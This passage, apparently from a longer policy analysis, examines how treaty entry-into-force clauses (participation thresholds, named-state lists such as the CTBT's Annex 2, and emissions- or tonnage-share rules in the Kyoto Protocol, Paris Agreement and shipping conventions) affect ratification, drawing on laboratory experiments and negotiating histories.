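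In one version, three participants could each gain about 3.3 units, on a starting 20, by going ahead without the fourth player, but they did so only 23% of the time. In another version, where they could each gain about 18.3 units, they went ahead 37% of the time. When all four took part, the rates were 69% and 91%. So a threat to give up if one player stayed out was often credible, even when carrying it out meant forgoing a large gain.

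Two things weaken that conclusion. First, any one of the three players could veto an agreement, so the success rate would be 23% even if each accepted about 61% of the time. Most players may therefore have been willing to proceed. Second, the groups stayed together for twenty rounds, so refusing was partly a way to wait for the fourth player. This seems to have worked, since in the first version the share of agreements that included everyone rose from 70% in the first five rounds to 86% in the last five.

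Insisting on unanimity is also risky. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, groups held non-binding votes on how to share the cost of reaching a target whose level was uncertain. Many groups agreed unanimously on the best total contribution and then mostly kept their word. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had never voted. The failed vote may have discouraged them, or they may have been less cooperative to begin with.

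### Weaker obligations and wider membership

Another way to attract members is to ask less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten, without a participation threshold. In one version, members had to contribute the amount that was best for them collectively. Theory predicted that three students per group would join, and on average 3.5 did. These groups contributed no more in total than groups with no agreement.

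A second version of the experiment halved members' obligation. In theory this should have doubled membership to six, because staying out saves less when members have less to do. Membership averaged 3.2 instead, and contributions fell by about 30%.

Membership rose to 5.1 only in a third version, in which each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. Players could join knowing that they would not be bound to more than they had proposed. Larger groups settled on weaker obligations, and players became less likely to join after a round with a demanding obligation. On average, members still contributed 83% of what would have been best for them as a group. The result suggests that states may care about having a say in a treaty's obligations as well as about how heavy those obligations are, so simply weakening the text may not attract more members.

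### From students to governments

In both of McEvoy's experiments, players knew the obligations before they joined, decided one after another, and could see when their membership was needed. Governments deciding whether to ratify a treaty are in much the same position. *Not It* (2010) also found that when free riding paid more, players were quicker to declare that they would not join, which left the others to fill the required places.

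The biggest difference is that software carries out the agreement in the laboratory, so members can't cheat or withdraw. If too few players join, the agreement lapses, and in most of the experiments the others can't propose a new one that excludes the player who refused. The high success rate of unanimity in McEvoy's first experiment therefore shows what happens when the threat to give up is certain to be carried out, but it doesn't show that governments could make such a threat believable.

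Players also lose little when an agreement fails in the laboratory, because another round starts almost at once and average earnings in the European experiments ranged from only about €11 to €24. They can therefore block an unfair agreement on principle. A government that did so might lose years of benefits, which should make it more willing to tolerate free riders. But it may have stronger reasons than resentment to refuse if the outsider is a commercial or military rival.

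Real states also differ from one another far more than the players did. When McEvoy and colleagues had half the players gain 5 units from each payment and half gain 4, they found no significant effect on how often agreements formed. But Bayle and Willinger (2025), in *Efficiency of the Minimum Approval Mechanism With Heterogeneous Players*, found that under another device for encouraging cooperation, even minor differences in starting wealth markedly reduced contributions, by more than their theory predicted.

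Most treaties are open to nearly 200 states, not ten. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) argue that larger groups are more likely to contain people who disagree, so agreements that leave some players out should form even less often if they need unanimous approval. This argument is weaker for a technology that only a few states can build.

A government is a group with its own voting rules. In *Restraining free-riders*, Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups act as single players in a contribution game. Groups that decided by majority contributed about as much as individuals did, while those that needed unanimity contributed less. Countries where several bodies can each veto ratification may therefore cooperate less than the student experiments suggest.

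### Treaty data and the selection problem

Treaty records show what governments did, but they make it harder to tell what a clause caused. *Reaching for the Threshold*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules make multilateral treaties easier to ratify. That would fit the idea that a threshold makes it safe for a country to ratify before others do.

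A higher threshold may delay entry into force even if it makes states readier to ratify. Suppose ten states a year ratify a treaty with a threshold of 20, so that it enters into force after two years. If a threshold of 40 reassured states enough that fifteen ratified each year, they would ratify sooner on average, but the treaty would take two years and eight months to enter into force. The higher threshold could therefore appear helpful in a study of individual ratifications and harmful in a study of delay.

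The more serious difficulty is that drafters choose a threshold with the likely ratifiers in mind. Suppose they expect twenty ratifications a year for a popular treaty and set its threshold at 60, and expect five a year for an unpopular one and set its threshold at 20. If they are right, the popular treaty enters into force after three years and the unpopular one after four. Adding ten to the threshold would delay the popular treaty by six months and the unpopular one by two years if the rates stayed the same, but someone comparing the two treaties might conclude that high thresholds speed up entry into force.

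This selection problem can also bias the comparison the other way. If drafters reserve demanding clauses for subjects where governments distrust one another, those treaties will be slow whether or not the clause helps.

Simply comparing treaties' ratification thresholds with how long they took to enter into force can be misleading. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed almost twice as many ratifications as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but entered into force in less than half the time. There were also fewer states in 1969, when the Vienna Convention opened for signature. A researcher can adjust for the number of states, the subject and the period, but it is much harder to measure how much governments wanted a treaty. The drafters probably had a better idea of this than a researcher could get from any later dataset.

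Gerber and colleagues cite a 2001 analysis by Rutz, which found that a negligible number of international environmental treaties lacked a threshold. Researchers in that field can therefore compare stricter clauses with looser ones, but can say little about what would happen without a clause.

Member counts are also a flawed measure of a threshold's effect. A treaty with a threshold of 60 must have at least 60 members on the day it enters into force, so among treaties in force, those with high thresholds will tend to have more members even if the thresholds attract nobody. Leaving out treaties that never entered into force makes this worse, because it removes the cases in which a high threshold failed. Survival analysis partly deals with this by keeping those treaties in the data and recording them as not yet in force.

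The same caution applies to claims that treaties with stricter obligations attract fewer members. Negotiators often weaken a text to win over particular states, so the obligations partly reflect who was expected to join. Dannenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the obligations themselves.

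## Requiring named states to join

Researchers can't easily use data on many treaties to separate the effect of a clause from the effect of how much governments wanted the treaty. The history of a single clause sometimes makes this easier, if someone recorded what each government asked for and why. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) provides such a record for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Johnson, a researcher, reported on the talks in Geneva from 1994 to 1996 and later interviewed several of the ambassadors.

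### What Article XIV and Annex 2 require

Under Article XIV, the CTBT can't enter into force until all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. If they have not all done so within three years of the treaty's opening for signature, the states that have ratified may hold a conference on how to speed up ratification. They have held one about every two years since 1999, but the conference decides by consensus and can't waive the requirement.

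Annex 2 also gives the rule by which negotiators picked the 44. Each state had to meet three criteria:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It appeared in one of two publications of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): a list of nuclear power reactors from April 1996 or a list of research reactors from December 1995.
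- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.

An article-by-article analysis published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, explains the reasoning. The Conference had admitted new members, including Israel, on 17 June. Its membership on 18 June therefore included the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the three "threshold states" (India, Israel and Pakistan), which had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of that treaty. Using the reactor lists excluded members without a reactor and tied the choice of states, at least indirectly, to the treaty's subject.

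The third criterion kept Yugoslavia off the list. After the old Yugoslav federation, which had held a seat in the Conference, broke up, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia claimed to be the same state. Several members rejected the claim, so the Conference kept the seat but left it empty. Listing Yugoslavia might have amounted to recognising the claim. It would also have made entry into force depend on a ratification that no undisputed government could give. Johnson adds that the criterion excluded Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

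A neutral-looking rule can still produce an odd list. Slovakia is on the list, but the Czech Republic is not, because it had no seat in the Conference, though it also had nuclear power stations. Zaire is on the list because it had a research reactor, and it ratified in 2004 as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Why negotiators wanted eight states and listed 44

Several governments first proposed much looser conditions. Japan suggested that any 30 ratifications should be enough, while Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. A Swedish draft of 1993 required 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states, and the United States also treated those five as the minimum. Britain, France, Russia and later China wanted to require the three threshold states as well. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple count did not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.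 He was right, because 60 states without a weapons programme could have brought the treaty into force among themselves.

Rivalry lay behind most demands to name particular states. Pakistan wanted India bound, Egypt and other Arab states wanted Israel bound, and China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Johnson suggests that Russia may have been mainly concerned about China, which it thought might not join without India. An Indian refusal would have made restraint riskier for China and Pakistan, and a named-state clause makes most sense in that situation. Britain's insistence is harder to explain, since none of the three threshold states seriously threatened it. Its government saw the treaty chiefly as a way to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and thought the treaty would fail at that unless those three joined.

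On 4 March 1996, British diplomats floated a formula that identified the eight almost openly. It covered states on the IAEA list that no treaty already barred from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone found something to dislike:

- Japan and South Africa feared that it would put the threshold states in the same legal category as the five, and so give them a status that the Non-Proliferation Treaty denied them.
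- Egypt rejected anything that might legitimise Israel's nuclear position.
- Israel, which keeps its nuclear status deliberately unclear, preferred to be one name among more than forty.
- Some of the five didn't want to share their special standing.
- India complained that the formula singled it out, and China joined it in calling the formula discriminatory.

A longer list could include the same eight states without giving the reason for requiring them. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, first drew such a list from the treaty's planned monitoring network. His draft of 28 May required ratification by the 37 states due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, on the theory that hosting one was already a kind of commitment. India called this coercive and responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the network. Two days later, Ramaker replaced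 the list of 37 states with the list of 44.

### The American waiver and British opposition

American negotiators worried that a strict list would make the treaty harder to bring into force, and they suggested two ways to loosen it. The first would have required only 95% of the listed states to ratify, so two states on a list of 44 could have stayed out. The second was a waiver conference, where the ratifying states could decide to bring the treaty into force without the rest. They could hold it if the treaty was not in force two years after it opened for signature and all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified.

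A majority of them would have been enough, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson 2019), an account by a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office. Britain did not support the idea, and France and Russia were sceptical for most of 1995. Mexico, Japan and Brazil liked the principle of a waiver but objected that this one left the five nuclear-weapon states with a veto. China thought it discriminated against the five, because only they would be indispensable.

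Ramaker made a last attempt on 20 June 1996. He proposed that if at least 75 states had ratified after five years, but not all the listed ones, the treaty would enter into force automatically 180 days later. Before then, any state that had ratified could call a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. A state that disagreed with its decision could postpone its own obligations. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia refused.

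Britain softened its position too late to change Article XIV, which one senior European diplomat called "Britain's Revenge". Officials telephoned Weston during the G7 summit in Lyon at the end of June and told him to be more flexible, after President Clinton had raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major. By then Ramaker was presenting his final text, and the American government soon decided that reopening it might mean losing the treaty.

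### India's objection

India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period, which it had put at ten years. It also regarded the clause as an attempt to force it to join and, as UNODA records, called the clause contrary to customary international law. The legal argument was weak, because making entry into force depend on a state's ratification doesn't oblige the state to ratify, and Ramaker put on record that Article XIV created no obligations for states outside the treaty. India's political objection was stronger, since other governments could blame a listed state for every year of delay.

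India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had indicated that India would not block the treaty unless the entry-into-force clause required India to join, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The clause did, and the Conference on Disarmament could adopt a text only by consensus, so India blocked it in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote. It passed on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

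Moving the text to New York overcame India's veto over adoption, but India could still block entry into force. Every government knew by then that India, one of the 44 states that had to ratify, had declared it would not sign.

### Thirty-five states that could not lawfully test anyway

Carlson counts 35 of the 44 that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states and so had already given up the right to possess or test nuclear weapons. The other nine are the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

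Requiring the 35 therefore added little protection. Their ratifications would bring money, political weight and access for inspectors, but a count clause could have secured enough of these without giving each state a veto. The risk was considerable, because a state can fail to ratify for reasons unrelated to testing, such as a crowded legislature or a quarrel with a neighbour. According to dates listed by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, 31 of the 35 had ratified within ten years of the treaty's opening for signature. Even that high rate left four states blocking the treaty. Colombia ratified in 2008 and Indonesia in 2012. Egypt and Iran never have, so the treaty would remain out of force even if every nuclear-armed state ratified.

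North Korea is the best argument for a long list. In 1996 it was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Britain's narrow formula would have left it out, and ten years later it tested a nuclear bomb. But listing North Korea didn't prevent the test. It only ensured that North Korea's refusal to join would keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

### The missing states in December 2026

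Nine of the states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force have not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Many reference works still count eight, which was correct from February 2012, when Indonesia ratified, until 2 November 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives the old figure even though its own chronology records Russia's withdrawal.

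The treaty's total number of ratifications has risen since 2023, even though losing Russia's ratification moved the treaty further from entry into force. Papua New Guinea's ratification in March 2024 offset that loss in the total, and Tonga ratified on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Neither country is among the 44 that must ratify.

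The United States signed on the first day, but its Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles, according to ADST (2016), an association that collects diplomats' recollections. Postponing the vote had proved difficult because the Senate had scheduled it by unanimous consent, and opponents argued that only unanimous consent could cancel it, the State Department's International Information Programs reported that week. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek approval "immediately and aggressively" but never did, and in 2018 the first Trump administration ruled out doing so.

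Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, after the US Senate had refused to. It withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing that refusal and saying that it wanted to "mirror" the American position. President Putin added that Russia would not test unless the United States did first. As a signatory, Russia must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and some people took the order to concern missiles. On 2 November, Trump repeated on television that the United States needed to test, and accused Russia and China of testing secretly. Both deny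 it, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

In 2026 the American government alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the text of a speech given on 9 October, describes the available seismic data as inconclusive. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026). This was not a nuclear test, and the speech nine days later still described a resumption of American nuclear testing as a threat.

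### Two treaties that named only three states

Two earlier nuclear treaties had short lists of states that had to ratify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, could enter into force once the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had negotiated it, ratified it. They signed on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October, just over two months after the signing.

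China and France never joined, and both kept testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice and based their cases partly on the treaty. China's last atmospheric test, in 1980, was also the world's last. Johnson argues in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that the treaty constrained both countries although neither was legally bound by it. If it did, the effect was slow, and both could still test underground.

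The Non-Proliferation Treaty named the same three states and entered into force without China and France, which did not join until 1992. If the clause had named all five nuclear-weapon states and those two had still joined in 1992, the treaty would have entered into force 24 years after it opened for signature. Instead, it gained members during those years and built a system that led many other states not to acquire nuclear weapons.

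The comparison makes short lists look somewhat better than they are. The three named governments had sponsored both treaties and gave up relatively little under them, since they could still test underground and kept their weapons. The CTBT required more of its named states, and at least one of them did not want the treaty. Still, the drafters of the earlier treaties knew that China and France were unwilling and left them off the list.

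### Did Annex 2 cause the failure?

If failure means that the treaty is not in force, states' ratification dates help show whether and when it would have entered into force under other clauses. The table assumes that every state would have ratified when it actually did, and that each clause had the CTBT's 180-day wait.

| Clause proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Any 30 states (Japan) | In force September 1999 |
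| Any 60 states (Australia and Indonesia) | In force January 2001 |
| 75 states after five years (Ramaker, June 1996) | In force March 2002, unless a ratifying state had called a conference |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states (Sweden) | Not in force: China, Russia and the United States missing in 2026 |
| Waiver conference, once the five had ratified (United States) | Not in force, for the same reason |
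| The five and the three threshold states (Britain, March 1996) | Not in force: six of the eight missing in 2026 |

Naming states did keep the treaty out of force, but the length of the list has not mattered so far, because China and the United States alone would have blocked any clause that named the five. The American version of the lost waiver also could not have operated until those two states ratified. This weakens a common complaint, shared by Carlson, that links the long delay to the waiver's absence.

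The assumption about dates favors the count clauses, because under Annex 2 a government could ratify knowing that the treaty would not bind it until all its rivals had joined. Russia ratified after the US Senate had rejected the treaty. It might not have done so if ratifying had meant giving up tests while the United States remained free to resume them. France and Britain might also have waited.

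It is also uncertain whether a looser clause was available. China, Russia and Britain all presented their demand as firm, but Johnson suspects that they would have settled for less. A former American official recalled a memo in which Moscow suggested a treaty among the five alone if the talks failed, and China's ambassador called other issues treaty-breaking but never this clause. This evidence is thin, but together with Britain's late change of instructions, it suggests that a compromise might have been possible if negotiators had taken up the question earlier. They had neglected it for two years, partly because such clauses had been settled easily at the end of previous talks.

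Most of the evidence suggests that a different clause would not have brought in the missing states. India's prime minister reportedly authorised nuclear tests in May 1996, before Ramaker had circulated any draft clause, though his government fell within days and India did not test until 1998. Russia blamed the United States rather than Article XIV, and the US debate over ratification has centred on what the treaty prohibits and whether anyone can verify it.

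Pakistan's behaviour fits the theory behind such clauses especially poorly. British officials expected a strict rule to reassure Pakistan, which could sign first at no risk, and expected India to follow to avoid being alone. Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but, despite this protection, declined to sign until its regional situation changed.

The clause may still have made some refusals firmer. It led India to withdraw from the monitoring network and to veto a text it had offered not to block. The analyst George Perkovich had warned negotiators in June 1996 that making the treaty depend on India would inflame Indian domestic politics, and that requiring India to join would defeat the treaty's purpose if it was unlikely to sign. The clause also gives the missing states little reason to reconsider. Because there are nine of them, none can bring the treaty into force alone,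 and each can say that its ratification would change nothing.

A treaty already in force might have put more pressure on senators. With Japan's threshold of 30, the CTBT could have taken effect a month before the Senate voted, and senators would have been deciding whether to join a working organisation or let others run it. The Clinton administration had used that argument successfully in 1997 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the test ban needed about eighteen more votes, and the argument seems unlikely to have won them all.

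If the treaty had entered into force without the missing states, it would also have achieved less than its supporters sometimes imply. The Arms Control Association regrets that inspectors can't visit suspicious sites until the treaty is in force, but even under a count clause they could not have demanded entry to China's Lop Nur test site unless China had ratified. The treaty would still have created a permanent legal ban and a right of inspection among more than 170 states, probably including France and Britain. If Russia had also been a party, it would have had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons before leaving.

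## Requiring a share of emissions, tonnage or another quantity

Unlike the CTBT, a share clause does not list the states that can block the treaty, but anyone with a table of the covered quantity by state can identify them. If the ratifying states must hold a share *T* of the total, any state or group of states that holds more than 1 − *T* can block the treaty.

Under this rule, one state's refusal also adds to the power of others. If states with a combined share *R* have ruled out ratifying, the share that can still stay out without stopping the treaty, or the margin, is 1 − *T* − *R*. Any remaining state that holds more than the margin is a blocking state. Raising the threshold makes the treaty cover more of the problem but shrinks the margin by the same amount.

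### How Kyoto's negotiators settled on 55%

Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, followed the protocol's entry-into-force clause from the first proposals to the final text. Small island states wanted a simple count of 30 ratifications, and Switzerland wanted 20. Iran and its allies wanted every industrialised country to ratify, and to carry out its existing climate commitments first. Norway proposed requiring both a number of ratifications and a share of emissions, and negotiators adopted that combination.

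Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks, first proposed a threshold based on worldwide emissions. His October 1997 draft required 50 parties that together emitted three gigatonnes of carbon a year, just under half the world total. Because developing countries had not officially reported their emissions, negotiators instead counted only the carbon dioxide of industrialised countries, most of which had submitted figures.

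The negotiators then argued about how high to set the threshold. Japan and Canada wanted 75%, while the developing countries wanted no more than 50%. Estrada insisted on a footnote warning ministers that 75% would give one party a veto, without saying that he meant the United States. He then proposed 60% and later 55%. In the final session Canada asked for 65% and Japan for 60%, and Estrada ruled that there was no consensus to change his figure.

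In the conference's official table, the United States accounted for 36.1% of the total, the fifteen states then in the European Union for 24.2%, Russia for 17.4% and Japan for 8.5%.

| Threshold | Share needed to block | Who could block, among the four largest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 50% | The US with the EU or Russia |
| 55% | More than 45% | The US with the EU or Russia |
| 60% | More than 40% | The US with the EU, Russia or Japan; the EU with Russia |
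| 65% | More than 35% | The US alone; the EU with Russia |
| 75% | More than 25% | The US alone; any two of the other three |

Canada's last proposal would thus have restored the American veto. At 55%, the United States could block the protocol together with either the EU or Russia. Depledge writes that any two of the three could block it, but the EU and Russia together held 41.6%, which left 58.4% for everyone else, more than the 55% required.

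### How Russia became a blocking state

In March 2001 the Bush administration rejected the protocol, which reduced the margin from 45% to 8.9%. Russia's share was almost twice that, so it could now block the treaty alone. The EU as a group could have too, but it wanted the treaty. Japan's share was just too small to block it alone, but would have been enough when combined with Canada's or Australia's. When Australia refused to ratify in June 2002, the margin fell to 6.8%, which was less than Japan's share, but Japan had just ratified.

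The protocol met its other condition, a minimum of 55 parties, when Iceland joined in May 2002, according to McLean and Stone in *The Kyoto Protocol*. By March 2003 it had 105 ratifications, but these covered only 43.9% of the emissions, about eleven points short of the required 55%, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003). Apart from the United States, only Russia had a large enough share of emissions to close the gap.

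The 50% threshold that developing countries had wanted would still have required the United States or Russia to ratify, because the other industrialised countries accounted for only 46.5% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. With a 40% threshold, the Kyoto Protocol could have entered into force almost two years earlier, because ratifications reached that level in December 2002, when Poland and Canada joined.

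Estrada's worldwide measure would also have kept Russia from blocking entry into force on its own. The United States emitted about 1.35 gigatonnes of carbon and Russia about 0.65, out of a world total slightly more than six. All other countries together emitted about four gigatonnes, and the draft required ratification by countries emitting three. But the clause would then have depended on large developing countries, whose emissions the protocol did not cap.

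Russia was an odd state to depend on because it did not have to cut its emissions. Its limit was its 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had brought emissions about 30% below that by 2000. Russia's absence would have had little direct effect on how much the protocol reduced emissions, although other countries would have lost a source of cheap credits. The clause weighted Russia by its 1990 emissions, which had little to do with how much it would contribute to reducing them.

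### What Russia obtained

The Kyoto Protocol let countries offset some emissions with the carbon that their managed forests absorb, up to a cap for each country. The parties to its parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set the caps at a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001. Their decision, *Land use, land-use change and forestry*, gives Japan 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, Canada 12 million, and Russia 17.63 million, which a footnote raises to 33 million. No other country received more than 1.24 million.

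The conference presented this increase as a correction, but it appears to have been the product of bargaining. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft dated 9 November, gave the corrected cap as 25 million tonnes. The UNFCCC version dated the next day gave it as 33 million, although both were described as correcting an error in the same earlier text.

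The extra credits came to about 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years that the protocol's first limits covered. They were worth less than they might seem, because Russia already had far more emission allowances than it needed and the United States, which would probably have been the largest buyer, had refused to ratify. That refusal gave Russia its veto but also made the treaty less valuable to it. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, cite estimates from 2001 that Russia could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year from selling credits. By 2004, an estimate that took account of the American refusal put the figure at between $150 million and $2 billion.

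The larger benefit Russia sought was membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can each demand terms from an applicant. The EU wanted Russia to raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, arguing that cheap gas subsidised Russian exporters. An April commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, proposed that Russia raise its gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years and use Kyoto, "a big, valuable card", to persuade the EU to accept this compromise.

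Something close to this happened six weeks later, on 21 May, when the EU dropped its demand for world-level prices and signed an agreement supporting Russian membership, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Russia also won more time on other matters. According to European Sources Online, Russia did not have to open telecommunications to competition until 2007 and could keep charging foreign airlines for flying over its territory until 2013. President Putin promised to speed up ratification of Kyoto but gave no date. The lower house of parliament approved ratification in October by 334 votes to 73.

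McLean and Stone point out that raising gas prices to world levels would have cut Russia's emissions much more than joining Kyoto did. The EU may therefore have given up something better for the climate in exchange for the treaty's entry into force.

### Whether these were the price of ratification

Putin came close to confirming the trade. He told reporters that the EU's flexibility "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", according to the German broadcaster DW. That same month, his envoy to the EU had said that ratification would depend on whether others satisfied Russia's interests, and gave the WTO as an example. Henry and Sundstrom interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington. An economist at the campaign group Environmental Defense told them that the group had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the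 EU gave way on gas.

However, neither side formally acknowledged a bargain, and Putin said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. If there was a deal, the EU took a risk by delivering its part first. A Moscow analyst told VOA, the American broadcaster, that he was surprised Russia did not have to ratify at once.

Russia had other reasons to hesitate. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the protocol would stifle economic growth, and a leading climatologist denied that the science supported it. Most economists disagreed with Illarionov. Environmental Defense calculated that Russia would use only 86% of its allowance even if its economy doubled by 2012. Genuine doubt may explain some of the delay, though Putin also had an interest in letting the critics talk. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that concessions elsewhere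 and Russia's image in Europe mattered more to the final decision than the protocol's own benefits. *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?* likewise finds a mixture of external and internal pressures.

The link with the WTO seems very likely. It is harder to show that Russia would have refused without it, since European leaders were pressing Putin personally and ratification required him to give up almost nothing. The forest credits can't have been enough on their own to secure ratification, because Russia received them in 2001 and then waited another three years.

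A broader test gives little support to the idea that states routinely traded their ratifications for concessions. McLean and Stone found that countries with greater domestic obstacles to ratification did not get more generous emission limits, and that generous limits did not make countries more likely to ratify. But their test measured obstacles at home, and Russia's leverage came from the emissions threshold in Article 25. Its parliament would have passed whatever Putin asked for. The threshold better explains the caps on forest credits, because the three countries with large allowances were all important to meeting it after the American refusal. However, Russia and Canada also have very large forests, which may explain their allowances.

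### The same numbers in the Paris Agreement

Article 21 of the Paris Agreement again requires 55 parties and a 55% share, but the share is of global greenhouse gas emissions. The shares come from UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, a table that the parties attached to the report of the Paris conference.

| Party | Share of the total | Year of the data |
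|---|---|---|
| China | 20.09% | 2005 |
| United States | 17.89% | 2013 |
| European Union (28 states) | 12.08% | 2013 |
| Russia | 7.53% | 2013 |
| India | 4.10% | 2000 |
| Japan | 3.79% | 2013 |

Counting the whole world's emissions made the clause much more robust. If the United States had refused, the remaining states would still have exceeded the threshold by 27.1 percentage points, more than any other state's share. China and the United States could not have blocked the agreement by themselves. Russia would have become a blocking state, as it had been under Kyoto, only if both had refused, and the three together would have passed the blocking share by half a percentage point.

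China and the United States both joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, supplying 38 of the 55 percentage points of global emissions it needed to enter into force. The number of parties passed 55, the other threshold, on 21 September. India joined on 2 October, and the EU followed on 5 October with seven of its member states. Only those seven states' emissions counted, about 4.6% of the world total, but they were enough to meet the emissions threshold. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. According to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, people had not expected it to do so before 2017 or 2018.

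The clause probably contributed little to how quickly the Paris Agreement entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol's clause used the same two numbers, and that treaty took almost seven years to enter into force. If the Paris Agreement had required only 55 parties, it would have entered into force just two weeks earlier. If the United States hadn't joined and every other state had ratified when it did, ratifications would still have passed 55% of emissions before the end of 2016. Almost any clause that didn't require particular states to join would have been met quickly.

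The Paris Agreement's obligations better explain why it entered into force so quickly. Each state sets its own emissions target and is not legally required to meet it, so governments had little to gain by holding out for better terms. The US government could also join by executive agreement, without going to the Senate, which would have been much harder if the limits had been binding. The approaching US presidential election gave supporters another reason to hurry.

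Basing the threshold on worldwide emissions may still have helped less visibly. Governments that remembered 2001 could see that one large refusal would not give another state a veto, so they had less to gain from waiting to be the last to join. But few of them had much reason to refuse, so Paris was not a hard test of the clause.

### Counting ships by the flag they fly

Shipping treaties usually count gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume, by the state where each ship is registered. Many owners register their ships in a country they have no other connection to because its fees, taxes or rules suit them. As a result, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together had about two fifths of the world's tonnage in 2016. A clause based on tonnage therefore gives the Marshall Islands, which has tens of thousands of inhabitants, more weight than the United States.

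The Ballast Water Convention, which aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species between seas, could enter into force only after 30 states with a combined 35% of world tonnage had joined. No single state could block it, because that would have taken more than 65% of world tonnage. More than 30 states had ratified by 2012, but the tonnage condition was not met until September 2016, when Finland joined with well under 1% of the world total. Panama, which joined a month later with about 18%, could have met it alone at any time from 2012.

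A clause can therefore take a long time to satisfy even when no state can block entry into force. The convention required ships to install treatment equipment that could cost a million dollars or more, and a registry that accepts such rules early may fear that shipowners will move to another flag. Ratifying can thus cause a state to lose some of the tonnage that the clause counts. The convention reduces this fear by having its members apply the same standards to visiting ships from non-parties, but they could do so under the treaty only once it was in force.

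The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships, most of which are scrapped in South Asia. Its drafters wanted both the states that register ships and the states that scrap them to join. To enter into force, it therefore needed 15 member states with 40% of world tonnage and a combined yearly recycling volume equal to at least 3% of their own fleets. Each member's recycling volume is taken from its busiest year in the previous ten.

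When a state with a large fleet ratifies, the tonnage condition becomes easier to meet but the recycling condition becomes harder, because the required recycling volume is 3% of the members' combined fleets. Liberia had about 15% of world tonnage when it joined in June 2023, so its accession raised the required volume by roughly seven million gross tonnes a year. Bangladesh, one of the largest shipbreaking countries, joined on the same day. The members would have had too little tonnage without Liberia and, once Liberia joined, too little recycling without Bangladesh. The two accessions brought the members to about 46% of world tonnage and a recycling volume of 3.3% of their fleets. The convention entered into force two years later, on 26 June 2025.

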